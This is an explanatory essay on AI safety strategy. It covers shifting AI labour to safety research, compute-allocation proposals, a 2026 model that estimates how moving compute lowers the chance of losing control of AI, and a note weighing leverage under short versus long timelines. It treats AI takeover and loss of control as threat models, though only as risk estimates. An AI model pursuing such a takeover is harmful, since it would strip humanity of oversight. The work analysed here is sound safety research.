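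Ord agreed that this was technically the correct approach. It is fairly easy to follow once a project has started, because the researcher can write for readers who will have no AI advice, but it is harder to use when choosing between projects. They also agreed that it could be important to influence whether the help comes at all, which depends partly on how AI companies use their computers.

### Redirecting AI labour

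To redirect human researchers, someone has to persuade them or the people who pay them. AI workers need only computing power and instructions, so a company's managers could move the equivalent of thousands of researchers to a new problem with one decision. This makes R much larger, but it doesn't automatically favour strategy research, because AI also makes direct work more productive.

The earlier estimate was that one more strategy researcher is worth two more people doing direct work when 50 researchers advise 1,000 people. If AI gives every engineer 100 assistants, one more engineer still increases output by 0.1%, and the net multiplier is still 2. But if the amount of AI labour depends only on computing power, one more engineer adds almost nothing, and someone who can improve what all the AI workers do is worth far more than an engineer. This advantage would last only until AI became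 good at strategy too.

Several groups want to reserve some of this labour for safety. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. More recent proposals rely on governments. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use a set share of their computing power for outside customers and another share for safety research, preferably done openly. They could use the rest for capability research, which makes models more powerful. If the share for customers were 100%, the rule would amount to a pause.

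*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, proposes acting only when there is a serious risk. Experts would first decide which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to serving customers, developing new applications, or making AI research safer.

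### Who would pay for the extra safety research?

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modelled what a company would give up by moving computing power to safety research. The company in the model uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety research. The model covers 18 months, during which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the top experts. Gan assumed a 75% chance of losing control of AI in this period if development continues at full speed, a figure taken from an AI Futures Project example.

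Customers immediately get less service if the company takes computing power from them, but nothing else is delayed. Taking the power from capability research instead makes customers wait longer for better models, which also gives safety researchers more time. At the allocation Gan examined, a percentage point taken from capability research therefore reduces the danger by 25% more than one taken from customers.

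Even so, taking computing power from customers can cause a smaller loss than slowing capability research. At the end of the 18 months, the company no longer needs capability research and can give customers the computing power it was using, so customers may lose a lot if that research is delayed. With a modest limit on lost services, Gan found that the computing power for extra safety research should come from customers if they could eventually use more than 63.5% of the company's total. Otherwise, it should come from capability research.

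Capability research becomes the better source of computing power if it already takes more than about 64% of the total, because slowing it slightly then causes little delay. This holds however much computing power customers could use. Anthropic's share may be this high, judging by its accounts. At least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, though that includes free users and internal use.

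In Gan's model, a company that increases safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 14.8%, by taking it from customers, reduces the chance of losing control from 75% to 58%. With the same loss to customers, it can reduce that chance to 51% by starting with more than a third of its computing power on safety and then cutting back. This works better because early findings protect against all the later dangers, and customers lose less while the models are weaker.

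These percentages depend on guesses about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan assumed it is productive enough that a one-year pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. If it were a tenth as productive, slowing capability research would reduce the risk by less than taking computing power from customers does.

### Moving one percentage point

Suppose the company in Gan's model moves one percentage point of its computing power from capability research to safety. Safety researchers get a fifth more computing power but learn only about 5% faster, because half of their learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns. The 18 months lengthen by about three days. By Gan's equations, the chance of losing control falls from 75% to about 72.5%. That is such a large gain for a three-day delay that it is a reason to doubt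 the inputs.

A more cautious way to value the change is to compare it with hiring safety researchers. The last three assumptions below are guesses.

- The company spends $22.2 billion a year on computing power, four times what Anthropic spent in the second quarter of 2026.
- The change lasts one year, so it moves $222 million, enough to pay for 695 person-years at $320,000 each.
- A dollar of computing power does a tenth as much good as a dollar spent on safety researchers, because too few people are available to use it well. The gain is then worth about 70 person-years.
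- There is an even chance that the company would have made the change anyway.
- Research and advocacy for the change take two person-years.

The break-even probability is 2 / (70 × 0.5), or about 6%. Hearing a talk about tax reminders made Brazilian mayors about 10 percentage points more likely to use them, but reminders are cheap and bring in money. With this change, the company would give up $222 million worth of capability research. If the chance is 1%, the net multiplier is about 0.2. At the same 1% chance, it would be about 0.9 if computing power were half as useful as researchers rather than a tenth.

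The company could also claim to have made the change without doing much differently. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety, but the estimate relied on best-effort labels for a single week. If a rule required 7%, the easiest way to comply would be to relabel some existing projects. Some research makes models both safer and more powerful, so even an honest company might struggle to classify it.

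### Is influence greater if AI comes soon?

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (MacAskill and Taylor, 2026), a research note from Forethought, questions the common assumption that people's work matters most if advanced AI comes soon. People usually assume this because they expect the danger to be greater and fewer people to be working on it. The note compares futures in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines "leverage" as how much good someone can expect to do in a given future, leaving aside how likely that future is.

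Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. To estimate how well it would go, Taylor multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation. For 2027 this is 76% × 97% × 57% × 50%, or 21%. For 2035 it is 80% × 96% × 65% × 55%, or 27%. MacAskill's estimates were 4.4% and 6.8%. Both thought 2045 would be worse than 2035, mainly because China would be more likely to lead.

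By these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in 2035 as in 2027. Reducing the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 future would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 future. MacAskill and Taylor warn that they might have reached a different ranking on another day.

They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that standard. If AI comes soon, people will be scarcer than money. People who care about safety already have close connections with the leading companies, though those connections will matter less if governments take over AI development or it moves to China. Strategy research has the same advantage when it is done for a company that is making decisions now.

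Money is hard to use quickly because new organisations take time to start and new researchers take time to train. MacAskill and Taylor therefore think funders have more leverage if advanced AI arrives around 2035. In that case, a funder might also have several years to pay for AI systems that do research. Once an AI can do a job, a funder can pay for as many copies as there are computers to run them, without finding and training each one.

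For work on making the future better if AI doesn't take over, such as preventing coups or improving public reasoning, they tentatively favour even longer timelines. That work is wasted if AI does take over, which they expect to be less likely if AI comes later.

Which future to prepare for also depends on how likely each one is. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI research is automated by 2027 and a 40% chance that it is automated later, by 2035. Suppose a researcher's year does twice as much good in the 2027 future, while a funder's dollar does 1.5 times as much in the 2035 future. If returns are logarithmic, effort should be proportional to probability times leverage. Researchers should then spend 75% of their time on the 2027 future (1.2 against 0.4), but funders should spend only half their money on it (0.6 against 0.6).

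Ord also wants people to spread their work across short, medium and long timelines, and thinks they neglect projects that would be useful only if AI comes late. He argues that even people who are right about the median date should prepare for the half of cases in which AI comes later.

A funder who saves money to have AI systems do research later is also betting that those systems will be available. Anthropic says that demand for computing power has usually exceeded what it has available, and that it buys most of its computing power well in advance under multi-year contracts. If AI companies are using the most capable systems for their own work, a funder may have to reserve computing power years ahead or persuade a company to share some.
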